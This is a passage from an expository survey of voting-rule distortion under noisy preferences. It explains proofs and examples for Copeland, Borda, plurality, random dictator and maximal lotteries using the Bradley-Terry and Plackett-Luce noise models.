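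If marking is voluntary, the best possible distortion is still 3, because voters may mark nothing. A rule can do better only if voters must mark every strong preference, so that a missing mark shows a weak one. The lower bound of 3 comes from an even split between candidates a and b, in which a's supporters are halfway between the two and b's supporters are at b. With compulsory marks, only b's supporters would mark their preference, so the rule could elect b.

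The guaranteed improvement shrinks as the number of candidates grows. With a ratio of two, the paper's lower bound for deterministic rules is 2 with two candidates, 2.2 with four and 2.88 with ten, and it approaches 3. In a long ranking, each candidate can be slightly less than twice as far from the voter as the one before, so the voter has nothing to mark even though the last candidate is hundreds of times as far away as the first.

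This worst case requires voters with no strong preference near the top of their ranking. If all voters mark a gap after their first few choices, the paper's rule has distortion well below 3. The paper suggests that most real voters probably have such a gap, because people often divide candidates into a few they like and many they don't, but it does not test this assumption on ballots.

On a related ballot, voters mark which candidates meet a threshold. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) uses thresholds relative to other candidates, so voters never state a distance. Frank and Peters report that these approvals allow a distortion below 3 if the distances between the candidates are known. Knowing those distances is realistic for hospital sites on a map, but less so for politicians.

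In the utility model, where deterministic rules based on exact rankings have distortion of at least order m², questions about preference strength can help much more. Abbaszadeh and colleagues cite work by Amanatidis and coauthors in which voters submit a ranking and state their exact utility for a few candidates. Asking each voter for one utility lowers the distortion to order m, asking for order log m utilities lowers it to order √m, and asking for order (log m)² makes it independent of m.

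## What voting noise does to each rule when votes follow distance (2024 to 2026)

The bounds given so far for the metric model hold only if every voter ranks a nearer candidate above a farther one, even when the two distances are almost equal. Many worst cases depend on this, and *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* points out that they often involve many voters who are almost indifferent between their favourite and the best candidate. In the even split that rules out a deterministic guarantee below 3, half the voters stand midway between the two candidates, and all of them vote for the worse one. Real people in that position would probably divide their votes.

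That paper therefore also studies decisive voters, who are much closer to their favourite than to their second choice. The 2024 noisy metric model keeps the nearly indifferent voters but lets them make mistakes. With this change, Copeland's guarantee improves, but random dictator and plurality veto lose their constant bounds.

### How the model generates mistakes

The probability that voter v ranks candidate a above candidate b is

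d(v, b)^θ / (d(v, a)^θ + d(v, b)^θ).

The odds in favour of a are therefore the ratio of b's distance to a's distance, raised to the power θ. θ is greater than 1, and votes become less noisy as it grows, approaching exact votes in the limit. If b is twice as far away as a, the voter ranks a higher with probability 80% when θ = 2 and 94% when θ = 4. If the distances are equal, the probability is 50%. A voter at the same position as a candidate never ranks a more distant one higher.

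The Plackett-Luce model generates a voter's full ranking by giving each candidate a strength, here 1/d^θ, where d is the candidate's distance from the voter. The voter picks a favourite with probability proportional to strength, then picks a second choice from the remaining candidates in the same way, and so on. For a single pair, this gives the formula above, which is a form of the Bradley-Terry model.

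Distortion is now the winner's expected total distance divided by the lowest total distance of any candidate, in the worst case over all positions of voters and candidates. The expectation is over the voters' mistakes and any lottery in the rule. The bounds below apply as the number of voters grows while m stays fixed.

### Three axioms for the noise

The choice of formula follows from three requirements:

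- **Scale-freeness:** multiplying all distances by the same number changes no probability.
- **Independence of other candidates:** the probability that a voter ranks a above b depends only on that voter's distances to a and b.
- **Strict monotonicity:** moving b farther away makes the voter more likely to rank a above b.

Distortion is a ratio of distances, so it is the same in miles and kilometres. Scale-freeness requires the vote probabilities to be independent of the unit too. A popular alternative violates this by giving each candidate a strength of e^(−d), where d is the distance from the voter. If the distances are 1 and 2, the voter prefers the nearer candidate with probability 73%. In units half as long, the distances are 2 and 4, and the probability rises to 88%. Under this model, scaling up the distances in any example would make voters almost always prefer the nearer candidate,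 so the worst-case distortion over all distances could not be better than without noise.

Under independence of other candidates, a pair's expected win rate stays the same when more candidates enter, so a bound that uses only one or two win rates cannot grow with m. The Mallows model, another common model of noisy rankings, breaks this axiom. It starts from a voter's true ranking, and two candidates are less likely to swap places when there are more candidates between them. If a voter prefers a to b, adding candidates between them would therefore raise the chance that this voter ranks a above b, even though neither a nor b had moved. Mallows also breaks strict monotonicity, because it uses the order of the distances but not their size.

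Independence is a restrictive assumption because people's choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Its main advantage is that a proof can treat each pair separately.

### A hundred small chances of error

Suppose θ = 2 and a voter is at distance 0.1 from B and distance 1 from each of 100 rivals. B's strength is 1/0.1² = 100, and each rival's is 1. The voter prefers B to any given rival with probability 100/101, or about 99%. But the rivals' strengths add up to 100, so the voter ranks B first only half the time. B loses first place if even one of the 100 comparisons goes the wrong way, though each has only about a 1% chance of doing so.

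If all voters are like this, electing B puts the winner at distance 0.1 from each of them. Random dictator elects B half the time and a rival half the time, for an expected distance of 0.55, or 5.5 times the optimum. Copeland elects B in any large electorate, because B wins about 99% of the vote against every rival.

Random dictator does worse still if nearly all voters stand exactly at B, because B's total distance is then tiny. Place all rivals 1 unit from B and a single voter between them, at the distance from B where B's strength is about equal to the rivals' combined strength. This voter has only a small chance of being the dictator, but a wrong choice then costs everyone else. In a large electorate, the expected factor is at least

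1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2.

At θ = 2, this is 6 with 100 rivals and 51 with 10,000. Random dictator's distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/θ), although it is 3 for any m when votes are exact. The proven upper bound is linear in m, so the distortion could grow faster than m^(1/θ).

### Why one majority win guarantees more with noise

The first step in deriving Copeland's bound is to find how much larger candidate W's total distance can be than candidate B's in a two-candidate election where W gets at least half the votes on average.

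With exact votes, the distortion is 3. That figure comes from an example in which the vote splits evenly, but with noise the voters at the midpoint divide their votes and W gets only a quarter of the total. To win, W needs supporters who are closer to W and are therefore better off if W is elected.

If W and B are distance 1 apart, a voter on the line between them at distance x from B prefers W with probability x^θ/(x^θ + (1 − x)^θ). The worst arrangement of this kind gives W the most votes per unit of distance from B, so we find the x that maximizes this probability divided by x.

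At θ = 2, the maximum is at x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, where a voter prefers W with probability 0.854. If 58.6% of the voters stand there and the other 41.4% stand at B, W gets 0.586 × 0.854 = 50% of the vote. The average distances are:

- to B: 0.586 × 0.707 = 0.414
- to W: 0.586 × 0.293 + 0.414 × 1 = 0.586

The ratio is √2, or about 1.41. In a full analysis, placing voters elsewhere, such as on the far side of B, does not give a higher ratio at θ = 2. As with exact votes, mirroring these positions shows that no other deterministic rule can improve on this guarantee with two candidates, unless it switches winners infinitely often as the vote share changes.

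### From two candidates to Copeland

With more candidates, a Copeland winner W either beats the best candidate B or beats some Y who beats B. At θ = 2, the winner of each pairwise contest has a total distance at most √2 times the loser's, so W's total distance is at most √2 × √2 = 2 times B's, however many candidates there are.

The bound for a single win depends on expected vote shares, while Copeland uses the actual votes. Hoeffding's inequality links the two. With 10,000 voters, a candidate whose expected share against a rival is 45% beats that rival with probability at most e^(−50). The proof applies a similar bound to all pairs at once. As the electorate grows, a Copeland winner is almost certain to have a chain of at most two wins in which every expected share is close to one half or higher.

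The table shows how the result changes with θ. The third column is the square of the second, so it is an upper bound on the distortion and may not be exact.

| θ | Worst factor after one win | Upper bound for Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 2.21 | 4.9 |
| no noise | 3 | 9 |

A bit more noise than at θ = 2 makes the guarantee slightly worse. In the new worst case, the group that stood at B is instead on the far side of B, where some of its members vote for W by mistake.

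The last row also shows that the proof can overestimate the loss. Multiplying the factors gives 9 for exact votes, although Copeland's distortion is 5, and the same can happen with noise. A formula that puts all three candidates in the same space gives the exact worst case for two wins, but nobody has yet solved it in closed form.

The same method applies to the weighted uncovered set, the rule that lowered the deterministic bound to 4.236 by allowing a winner to get as little as 38.2% of the vote against a rival. Its distortion is also independent of m with noisy votes. But at θ = 2, the two-candidate worst case for a 38.2% share is 1.207/0.382 − 1 ≈ 2.16, which exceeds Copeland's upper bound of 2. Copeland therefore has the lower worst-case distortion at θ = 2, whereas the weighted uncovered set has the lower one with exact votes. The order reverses because allowing the winner to lose narrowly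 to a rival helps only when votes are exact.

### Plurality still splits the vote

In the example with 100 rivals, plurality elects B, who has half of the first choices, while each rival has 0.5%. Plurality's main weakness is in elections with many equally good candidates, and noise does not remove this weakness.

Suppose 99 good candidates are at almost the same point and W is 1 unit away. Most voters (97.8%) are with the good candidates and divide their first choices evenly among them. The other 2.2% are 0.9 units from that group and 0.1 units from W. At θ = 2, W's strength for these voters is 100 and the other 99 candidates' combined strength is about 122, so 45% of them rank W first. That gives W 1% of all first choices, the same as each other candidate. A few more voters near W would make it the winner, even though its total distance from voters is 49 times that of a good candidate.

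With 100 candidates and θ = 2, plurality's distortion is therefore at least 49, and the general upper bound is about 120. With exact votes, plurality's distortion is 199. Noise lowers the constant factor, but the distortion still grows linearly in m for any fixed θ.

### Plurality veto loses its guarantee

Plurality veto depends on voters' first and last choices, and noise affects the two unequally. In one example, candidate B is 1 unit away from 999 rivals who all share the same location. A tenth of the voters are at the rivals' location, and the rest are 0.1 from B and 0.9 from the rivals.

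With exact votes, 90% of voters rank B first and B wins. At θ = 2, each of these voters ranks B first with probability 7.5%, because the small chances of preferring each rival add up, so B starts with 6.75% of the votes. The 10% of voters located at the same point as the rivals always rank B last, so their vetoes remove all of B's votes and a rival wins. The rival's average distance from voters is 0.81, which is 4.3 times B's average of 0.19 and above the guarantee of 3 for exact votes.

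With a million candidates, a similar example gives a factor of about 49. Only 1% of the voters are located with the rivals, and the others are 0.01 from B. In general, the distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/(θ + 1)). Alipour and Goyal, whose model has noisy votes but no distances, attribute this weakness to plurality veto discarding most of each ranking. In the election with 1,000 candidates, the discarded comparisons would identify B as the better candidate, since about 89% of voters prefer B to any given rival.

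### Why Borda gets worse with less noise

In Borda's bad example with exact votes, every voter ranked W above nine rivals at the same point. With noise, candidates at the same point each win half of their comparisons with one another. W's average win rate therefore falls from 90% to 45%, while B's rises to 95%, so B wins easily.

Misleading Borda now requires distant candidates. Suppose W is 1 unit from B, and 10,000 other candidates are together 10 units from B. Nearly all voters are at B. A small group of voters is 9 units from W and 10 units from both B and the distant candidates.

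Whether W or B gets more Borda points depends heavily on θ:

- At θ = 4, a voter at B ranks any given distant candidate above W with probability 1 in 10,001. On average, this costs W one point, and W loses another point to B directly, so each of these voters puts W 2 points behind. A voter in the small group ranks W above a given distant candidate with probability 60%, but ranks B above it with only 50%. Over 10,000 candidates, this puts W about 1,040 points ahead. W therefore wins even if the small group has only 0.2% of the voters, and W's total distance is then 51 times B's.
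- At θ = 2, a voter at B makes the same mistake with probability 1 in 101, which puts W about 100 points behind. A voter in the small group puts W about 525 points ahead. W needs a group with 16% of the voters to win, and its total distance is then only 1.4 times B's.

With more noise, comparisons with distant candidates show that W is farther than B from most voters. With little noise, the voters at B almost always prefer both W and B to the distant candidates, so these comparisons hardly separate the two, and the small group of voters decides the result.

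The same example explains how fast the distortion grows. If the distant candidates and the small group are t units from B, a voter at B gives W about m/t^θ + 1 fewer points than B. t has to be of order m^(1/θ) to keep this gap small. A voter in the small group gives W more points than B, by order m/t, so a group with a share of order t/m of the voters is large enough. B's average distance is then of order t²/m, while W's is about 1. W's average distance is therefore larger by a factor of order m/t², which is m^(1 − 2/θ).

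For θ above 2, no arrangement of voters and candidates is worse than this by more than a constant factor. At θ = 4 the distortion is of order √m, and as θ grows the exponent of m approaches 1, which matches Borda's linear distortion with exact votes. For θ up to 2, the distortion stays below a constant that does not depend on m.

| Rule | Distortion with noisy votes, for fixed θ | With exact votes |
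|---|---|---|
| Copeland | constant, at most 2 at θ = 2 | 5 |
| Borda | constant for θ ≤ 2, order m^(1 − 2/θ) for θ > 2 | 2m − 1 |
| Plurality | order m | 2m − 1 |
| Random dictator | at least order m^(1/θ), at most order m | 3 |
| Plurality veto | at least order m^(1/(θ + 1)) | 3 |

### How much depends on the assumptions

The number of voters matters most for Copeland. With a single voter, Copeland elects that voter's favourite, as random dictator does, and its factor in the example with 100 rivals is 5.5. Copeland does better in a large electorate because different voters' mistakes cancel out in each pairwise vote. Random dictator depends on one voter's mistakes however many people vote.

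Mistakes cancel only if voters make them independently. A false news story might lead many people to misjudge the same candidate in the same direction. If all voters in that example made identical mistakes, the electorate would behave like one voter and Copeland's factor would again be 5.5. The mistakes within one person's ranking can be related in any way, however, because Copeland's bound uses only the probability of each pairwise preference.

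The model also gives every voter the same θ. If θ varied between voters, the bound of 2 could fail, but a looser bound independent of m would still hold. Let D be the distance between W and B. For any θ above 1, the probability that a voter prefers W to B is at most twice the voter's distance from B divided by D. If W's expected share of the votes is at least half, then the voters' average distance from B is at least D/4. Electing W instead of B adds at most D to each voter's distance, so W's total distance is at most 5 times B's. Chaining two such wins gives a factor of at most 25.

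Copeland's guarantee improves because voters make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent. If they instead answered 10% of pairwise questions wrong, however close the choice, a candidate whom most voters truly prefer would still get most of the votes on average. In a large electorate, Copeland would therefore elect the same candidate as with exact votes, and its distortion would remain 5.

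Mistakes of this kind are even worse for random dictator. If all voters are located at B and each has a 1% chance of naming a distant candidate by accident, the rule elects that candidate 1% of the time. The rule's expected total distance is then positive while B's is zero, so its distortion is unbounded even with two candidates. The noisy metric model excludes this case because a voter located at a candidate never mistakenly ranks a more distant one higher.

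## How noisy comparisons reveal strength of preference (2025)

With exact votes and no distances, the distortion of every pairwise rule is unbounded or grows with m. The noisy metric model avoids this, but it still relies on the triangle inequality. Gölz and colleagues keep the noise without the distances, and assume that each utility is between 0 and 1 and that voters make more mistakes when their preferences are weaker. Under these assumptions, maximal lotteries have distortion that does not depend on m.

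### Errors that depend on the stakes

A voter with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with different utilities for each voter. A larger β makes voters more likely to choose the candidate who gives them more utility. At β = 5, a voter who gains 1 if x wins instead of y chooses x 99.3% of the time. A voter who gains 0.1 chooses x 62.2% of the time, and one who gains 0.001 does so 50.1% of the time.

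Alipour and Goyal describe one way such choices could arise. The voter perceives each candidate's utility with a random error and names the candidate who seems better. The formula above follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The errors easily outweigh a small difference in true utility but rarely outweigh a large one.

In the metric model, if the noise depended on differences in distance, scaling up all distances would remove it. That cannot happen here because utilities cannot exceed 1.

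### The shared second choice with noisy votes

Noise changes the result of the earlier four-candidate election, in which A, B and C each have a third of the first choices and everyone ranks W second. Without noise, W beat each rival two to one, even when voters had utility 0.999 for their favourite and 0.001 for W.

At β = 5, A's supporters choose A over W 99.3% of the time. The other two thirds of voters prefer W by only 0.001, so they split almost evenly. A therefore gets 66.4% of the vote against W. B and C do equally well, so W now loses to all three.

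Suppose instead that voters have utility 1/2 for both W and their favourite, so W is the best candidate. A's supporters then split evenly between A and W, while the other voters choose W 92.4% of the time. Overall, W wins 78.3% of comparisons with A. Noisy win rates can therefore distinguish these two electorates, which exact rankings could not do.

With exact votes, W won only because two thirds of the voters resolved a near-tie in the same direction. Alipour and Goyal compare the noisy model to smoothed analysis, a computer science method in which an adversary picks the worst possible input and random noise then alters it. The noise eliminates worst cases that depend on exact near-ties.

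### What pooling the answers loses

If one person answered the same question many times, with independent errors, the frequency of each answer would reveal how strong their preference was. But a pairwise rule has only win rates, which combine the answers of people with different preferences.

Pooling would do no harm if the probability of choosing x over y rose linearly with u(x) − u(y). The win rate would then depend only on the difference between the two candidates' average utilities, so a rule could always find the best candidate. Gölz and colleagues cite Caragiannis and Procaccia's randomly voting software agents as an inspiration for this idea.

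The Bradley-Terry curve is S-shaped instead. At β = 5, a preference of strength 0.1 moves the probability 12.2 percentage points away from 50%. A preference ten times as strong moves it 49.3 points, only about four times as far. Win rates therefore give strong preferences too little weight. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with any curve that is not a straight line, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

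### Two straight lines around the curve

A result that Gölz and colleagues call the linearization lemma limits how far a win rate can be from what we would expect from the average utilities.

Take one voter and let z = u(x) − u(y), which is between −1 and 1. For positive z, the curve flattens as z grows. It therefore stays below its tangent at z = 0 and above the chord, the straight line from its midpoint to its end at z = 1. Let T and c be the slopes of these two lines:

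- T = β/4 for the tangent
- c = σ(β) − 1/2 for the chord

For negative z, the curve is the mirror image, so it stays above the tangent and below the chord.

The voter's probability of choosing x, minus 1/2, is therefore at most T(u(x) − u(y)) if z is positive and at most c(u(x) − u(y)) if z is negative. Since T is at least c and utilities are never negative, both expressions are at most T u(x) − c u(y). This is linear in the two utilities, so we can average it over all voters. Write U(x) for x's average utility and w(x, y) for x's win rate against y. Then

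w(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ T U(x) − c U(y).

Swapping x and y gives the matching lower bound:

w(x, y) − 1/2 ≥ c U(x) − T U(y).

These inequalities hold however utilities vary among voters. At β = 5, T is 1.25 and c is 0.493. If x gets 60% of the votes against y, the first inequality implies that x's average utility is at least 0.08 plus 0.39 times y's average utility. With exact votes, x could get 60% even if its average utility were arbitrarily close to zero.

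The ratio of the slopes is

T/c = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For several values of β, the table shows this ratio, how often voters choose correctly when their preference is weak, and how often they choose incorrectly when it is as strong as possible.

| β | Correct answers, difference of 0.1 | Errors, difference of 1 | T/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1 in 3.7 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 1 in 8.4 | 1.31 |
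| 5 | 62.2% | 1 in 149 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 1 in 22,000 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 88.1% | 1 in 485 million | 10.00 |

### Why maximal lotteries achieves this ratio

Let B be the best candidate and U(L) the expected average utility of a candidate drawn from the maximal lottery. The proof takes three steps:

- The lottery does not lose to B on average, so the expected value of w(x, B), where x is the draw, is at least 1/2.
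- Averaging the first inequality of the lemma over the draws gives 0 ≤ T U(L) − c U(B).
- Therefore U(B)/U(L) ≤ T/c.

The distortion bound does not depend on the number of candidates, m, because the slopes depend only on β and a maximal lottery exists for any m, even when majority preferences form cycles.

The same three steps give the same guarantee for a candidate who beats every rival by a majority. But in a majority cycle, a deterministic rule has to elect someone who loses to a rival. Alipour and Goyal's upper bound for Copeland and Borda is twice the bound for maximal lotteries. They also prove that any deterministic rule that uses win rates rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 0.625β when β is large, compared with 0.5β for the lottery. Better proofs for deterministic rules of this kind therefore could not close the whole gap.

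### A small group that cares a lot

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee distortion below T/c from one answer per voter. Their example has a candidate A and m − 1 others. A small group of voters has utility 1 for A and 0 for every other candidate. The rest of the voters have utility 0 for A and a small utility for each of the others.

At β = 5, suppose this small utility is 0.1 and the small group makes up 19.9% of the voters. The group raises A's win rates as much as everyone else lowers them, so A's win rate against each rival is 50%. The rivals also have 50% win rates against each other, because all voters are indifferent among them. Yet A's average utility is 0.199 and each rival's is 0.080, which makes A 2.48 times as good as any of them.

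If each voter answers one question, a voting rule receives only independent coin tosses, and their distribution is the same whichever candidate is in A's position. Some candidate wins with probability at most 1/m, and that candidate may be A. In that case, the best candidate is at least 2.16 times as good as the rule's expected result with ten candidates, and at least 2.45 times as good with 100. As m grows and the utility of 0.1 shrinks toward zero, this factor approaches T/c, or 2.53.

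When votes were exact, a similar tie made distortion grow with m because a negligible preference counted as much as a strong one. With noise, a weak preference can be overweighted relative to its strength by a factor of at most T/c.

The ratio is highest when every candidate is nearly worthless to the average voter. If we lower the utility of 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio rises to 2.53, but A's average utility is only 0.025 and each rival's is 0.010. The largest difference in average utility that this type of example can produce at β = 5 is about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is a substantial loss, but it occurs when A is only about twice as good as the others.

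### When the lower bound applies

If each voter answers one question, the bound applies to every voting rule. If voters answer two or more, it applies to rules that give a Condorcet loser at most a 1/m chance of winning. A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses a majority vote against every rival.

The proof for this case uses the same example but raises the larger group's utility for the other candidates from 0.1 to 0.101, which lowers A's win rate against each of them to 49.9%. A is now a Condorcet loser, so such a rule elects A with probability at most 1/m, although A is still 2.46 times as good as the others.

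Copeland, Borda and maximal lotteries all satisfy the condition, so asking each voter more questions does not improve their worst case. For maximal lotteries, the upper and lower bounds on distortion are equal, so the distortion is exactly T/c. Random dictator does not satisfy the condition. In the first example election, it elected A with probability 40%, more than 1/3, even though A lost to both rivals.

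The example shows that a candidate who loses to everyone can be the best choice by a wide margin. The condition can therefore exclude the best candidate, though it sounds harmless because few people would want a rule that elects someone who loses to everyone. Only a rule that uses information about which answers came from the same person could identify this candidate as the best.

### What a second or third question could reveal

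Suppose we ask each voter in the tied example to compare A with two different rivals, and errors in the two comparisons are independent. A voter from the small group will nearly always choose A both times. Across the whole electorate, 62% of voters choose A both times or neither time, compared with 50% for any other candidate. Every candidate's win rate is still 50%, but we can tell from each voter's pair of answers that A is the candidate who divides the voters.

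They do not show whether A is the best candidate or the worst. If the small group instead had utility 1 for everyone except A, and the large group had utility 0.1 for A alone, 62% of the answers would still agree. Asking a third question distinguishes the two cases. In the original example, 23.8% of voters choose A three times and 19.3% reject A three times. In the reversed example, these figures are swapped.

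The general results that Halpern and colleagues survey rely on additional assumptions. In two studies, each voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the candidates, and two comparisons per person are enough to recover how the weights vary across the population. Another study gets similar results by asking people to pick the best of three. How long someone takes to answer may also help, because it can indicate how strong their preference is.

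More information is especially valuable if the goal is not the highest average utility. For example, one candidate may give every voter utility 1/2, while another gives half the voters 3/4 and the other half 1/4. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst-off voters would choose the first candidate. Halpern and colleagues explain that one answer per person cannot reveal this difference, because a population split between opposite strong preferences has the same 50% win rate as one in which everyone is indifferent.

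### One answer from each of many people

Maximal lotteries needs none of this to achieve its bound. Many people can each answer a single question, and nobody has to record who gave which answer. Some pairs may come up more often than others, as long as every pair comes up often enough to estimate its win rate.

Although distortion does not depend on m, the number of answers does, as in the metric model. Sampling errors also do a different kind of damage here. If every estimated win rate is within ε of the true one, the proof gives

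U(L) ≥ (c/T) U(B) − ε/T.

At β = 5 and ε = 0.05, the last term is 0.04. If the best candidate's average utility is 0.5, the guaranteed factor rises from 2.53 to about 3.2. If that average is 0.1, the right-hand side is slightly below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. In the earlier calculation, reaching ε = 0.05 with ten candidates took 67,500 answers, so a group choosing among options that few people value needs many more for a useful guarantee.

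Asking each person more questions reduces the sampling error, but Gölz and colleagues' error bound improves little once each person has answered on the order of m² questions, if all pairs are equally likely to come up. The remaining error comes from differences between people, so only asking more people can reduce it.

### How much depends on β

Maximal lotteries uses only the win rates, so running it doesn't require knowing β. But its distortion guarantee depends on β, which can't be inferred from win rates. For example, voters with β = 10 and utilities between 0 and 1/2 produce the same win rates as voters with β = 5 and utilities twice as high.

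The distortion guarantee depends on how often people make mistakes when their preference is as strong as it can be. Gölz and colleagues suggest 1% as an illustration, which gives β ≈ 4.60 and a distortion of 2.34. If the true rate were 0.1%, β would be 6.9 and the distortion 3.46. The 1% is assumed rather than measured, but a tenfold error in it changes the guarantee by less than half.

Voters may also differ in how carefully they choose. If β varies between 2 and 10, the same proof, using the steepest tangent and the shallowest chord, gives a bound of 6.57. This is worse than the bound of 5.00 when every voter has β = 10, but it still doesn't depend on m.

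The bound also implies that worst-case distortion can rise as voters become more accurate. At β = 100 the distortion is 50, and it grows without limit as votes become exact. Removing noise from the data can therefore increase distortion. Suppose we ask each person the same question nine times, with independent errors, and keep only the more frequent answer. At β = 5, a preference of strength 0.1 then produces the right answer 78% of the time instead of 62%, while a preference of strength 1 was already almost perfectly reliable. The weak preference now moves the win rate more than half as much as the strong one, up from a quarter. Nine separate answers contain more information than one, but keeping only the majority answer discards the information about how strong the preference is.

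### If errors follow another curve

Real errors may not follow the logistic formula, but the proof works for any curve that treats the two candidates symmetrically and lies between two straight lines through its midpoint. The bound is the ratio of the lines' slopes. If errors in perceived utility follow a normal distribution instead, and people with the strongest preferences again err 1% of the time, the bound falls from 2.34 to 1.89.

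The guarantee fails if people are no less accurate when they hardly care. Suppose voters answer 10% of questions wrong, however small the difference. In the election with W, the two thirds who gain 0.001 from W would then choose W over A 90% of the time. W would beat each rival with 63% of the vote, and distortion would be unbounded again. Such a curve jumps at zero, so no straight line can bound it from above. Stated cautiously, the result is therefore that pairwise data can bound distortion if people's answers become close to random as they approach indifference, and the bound depends on how gradually this happens.

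Follow-up work from 2026 builds on the bound. Alipour and Goyal compare Copeland and Borda against it, and Halpern and colleagues restate it as the best possible guarantee for anonymous comparisons. In the most direct reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address a different part of the paper, on how developers train language models with such data. They dispute how badly the standard training method must perform, but they also treat distortion proportional to β as the best achievable.

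## Copeland and Borda against rules that count top choices (2026)

The maximal lotteries rule has the best guarantee for noisy comparisons, but it chooses the winner partly at random. In February 2026, Alipour and Goyal analyzed more familiar rules under the same noise. With exact votes and unit-sum utilities, plurality's distortion grew at the slowest rate possible for a deterministic rule, while Copeland's and Borda's was unbounded. With noise, Copeland and Borda both have distortion of at most about β for any number of candidates, and rules that count first choices can do much worse.

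Voters in this model submit full rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model, as in the noisy metric model, but a candidate with utility u for a voter, between 0 and 1, now has strength e^(βu). The probability that a voter ranks one candidate above another is then the Bradley-Terry probability from the previous section, regardless of who else is running. The bounds apply as the number of voters grows while m stays fixed.

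Distortion compares the candidates' true utilities. Alipour and Goyal note that counting the utilities voters perceive when they vote, errors included, instead makes no difference in a large electorate, because errors with an average of zero cancel out in the totals.

### Copeland: two wins without squaring the loss

The previous section used two slopes, T = β/4 and c = σ(β) − 1/2, to show that a candidate who wins a pairwise vote has at least c/T times the loser's average utility. A Copeland winner W either beats the best candidate B or beats some Y who beats B. Applying this bound twice would show that B has at most (T/c)² times W's average utility, which is about 6.4 times at β = 5 but 100 times at β = 20.

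Alipour and Goyal prove a bound of 2T/c instead, which equals

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 5.07 at β = 5 and 20.0 at β = 20. The proof compares W and B with an imaginary candidate Z who gives every voter zero utility. Let h be the share of the vote Z would get against Y, and let U(x) be x's average utility.

- The Bradley-Terry curve is never steeper than T, so W's share against Y is at most T U(W) higher than Z's. W gets at least half the vote, so h ≥ 1/2 − T U(W).
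- B's share against Y is at least c(U(B) − U(Y)) higher than Z's. If a voter likes B more than Y, Z would win that voter's comparison with Y at most half the time, while B wins it more than half the time, by at least c times the difference in utility. If the voter likes Y more, the difference is negative, and B still does no worse than Z.
- B gets at most half the vote against Y, so h ≤ 1/2 − c(U(B) − U(Y)).

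Combining the two limits on h gives

c(U(B) − U(Y)) ≤ T U(W).

The proof then considers two cases, depending on Y's average utility. If U(Y) is at least half of U(B), then W's win over Y implies that U(W) is at least c/T times U(Y), and therefore at least c/(2T) times U(B). If U(Y) is less than half of U(B), then U(B) − U(Y) is more than U(B)/2, and the inequality above gives the same bound.

The loss does not get squared because the inequality limits the gap between B and Y to a multiple of W's utility, not Y's. At β = 5, Y's average utility is at most 2.53 times W's, and B's exceeds Y's by at most another 2.53 times W's, so the second win adds to the factor instead of multiplying it. Intuitively, if W is nearly worthless and still gets half the vote against Y, a completely worthless candidate would get almost half too. Few voters can then care much about Y, and B, who loses to Y, can't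 be much better.

### An election that comes close to the bound

For large β, Alipour and Goyal construct elections in which Copeland's factor is arbitrarily close to β. Here is such an election with β = 20.

| Share of voters | Utility of B | Utility of Y | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 18% | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 63% | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.020 |

W beats Y with 50.4% of the vote because 81% of voters gain 0.025 from W, which is enough for them to choose W 62% of the time. Y beats B with 50.2% because the first group nearly always chooses Y for a gain of only 0.2, while the second group's gain of 1 from B cannot raise its probability of choosing B above 100%. B beats W with 60.8%.

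Each candidate has one win, so a tie-break may elect W even though B is 16 times as good. If we replace Y with 100 identical copies, W wins without a tie-break, because W beats all the copies while each copy beats only B and about half of the other copies.

W also wins under Borda in the election with copies. Nearly all of W's comparisons are with copies of Y, so W's average win rate is 50.3%, and no other candidate averages above 50.0%.

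The loss is smaller when votes are noisier. For example, take β = 5 and 98 copies of Y. Suppose 19.5% of voters have utility 1 for Y and 0.6 for B, another 14.5% have utility 1 for B and 0.1 for W, and the remaining 66% have utility 0.1 for W. All other utilities are 0. Both rules then elect W, although B's average utility is 3.3 times W's.

### Borda has the same bound

Gölz and colleagues had proved that Borda's distortion is at most of order β² and, when β is large, at least close to β. Alipour and Goyal close most of this gap by proving that their upper bound for Copeland also holds for Borda.

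Now let W be the Borda winner. If W beats B, the one-win bound applies. If W loses to B, the proof uses W's average win rate, which is at least as high as B's and at least 50%, because the average over all candidates is 50%. Both inequalities remain true if we leave out the vote between W and B and average over only the other m − 2 candidates, since W got less than half of that vote and B got more than half.

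Let Ū be the average utility of those m − 2 candidates, and let h now be the average share that the worthless candidate Z would get against them. The steps used for Copeland also apply here, averaged over the m − 2 candidates:

- W's average share is at most h + T U(W).
- B's average share is at least h + c(U(B) − Ū). W does at least as well as B, so T U(W) ≥ c(U(B) − Ū).
- Z's average share h is at most 1/2 − cŪ, because voters choose a candidate they value over a worthless one more than half the time. W's average share is at least 1/2, so T U(W) ≥ cŪ.

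If Ū is at most half of U(B), the second line gives T U(W) ≥ c U(B)/2. Otherwise, the third line gives the same inequality. The factor is therefore at most 2T/c in both cases.

If the other candidates were as good as B, the comparison with B in the second line would put no lower limit on W's utility. The added requirement that W does at least as well as the average candidate rules this out.

The lower bound from Gölz and colleagues uses elections in which some candidates appear in more comparisons than others. Alipour and Goyal point out that adding identical copies of a candidate has the same effect, as in the example with Y. They also say that their upper bound holds even when some pairs are compared more often than others.

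### Plurality and the spoiler effect

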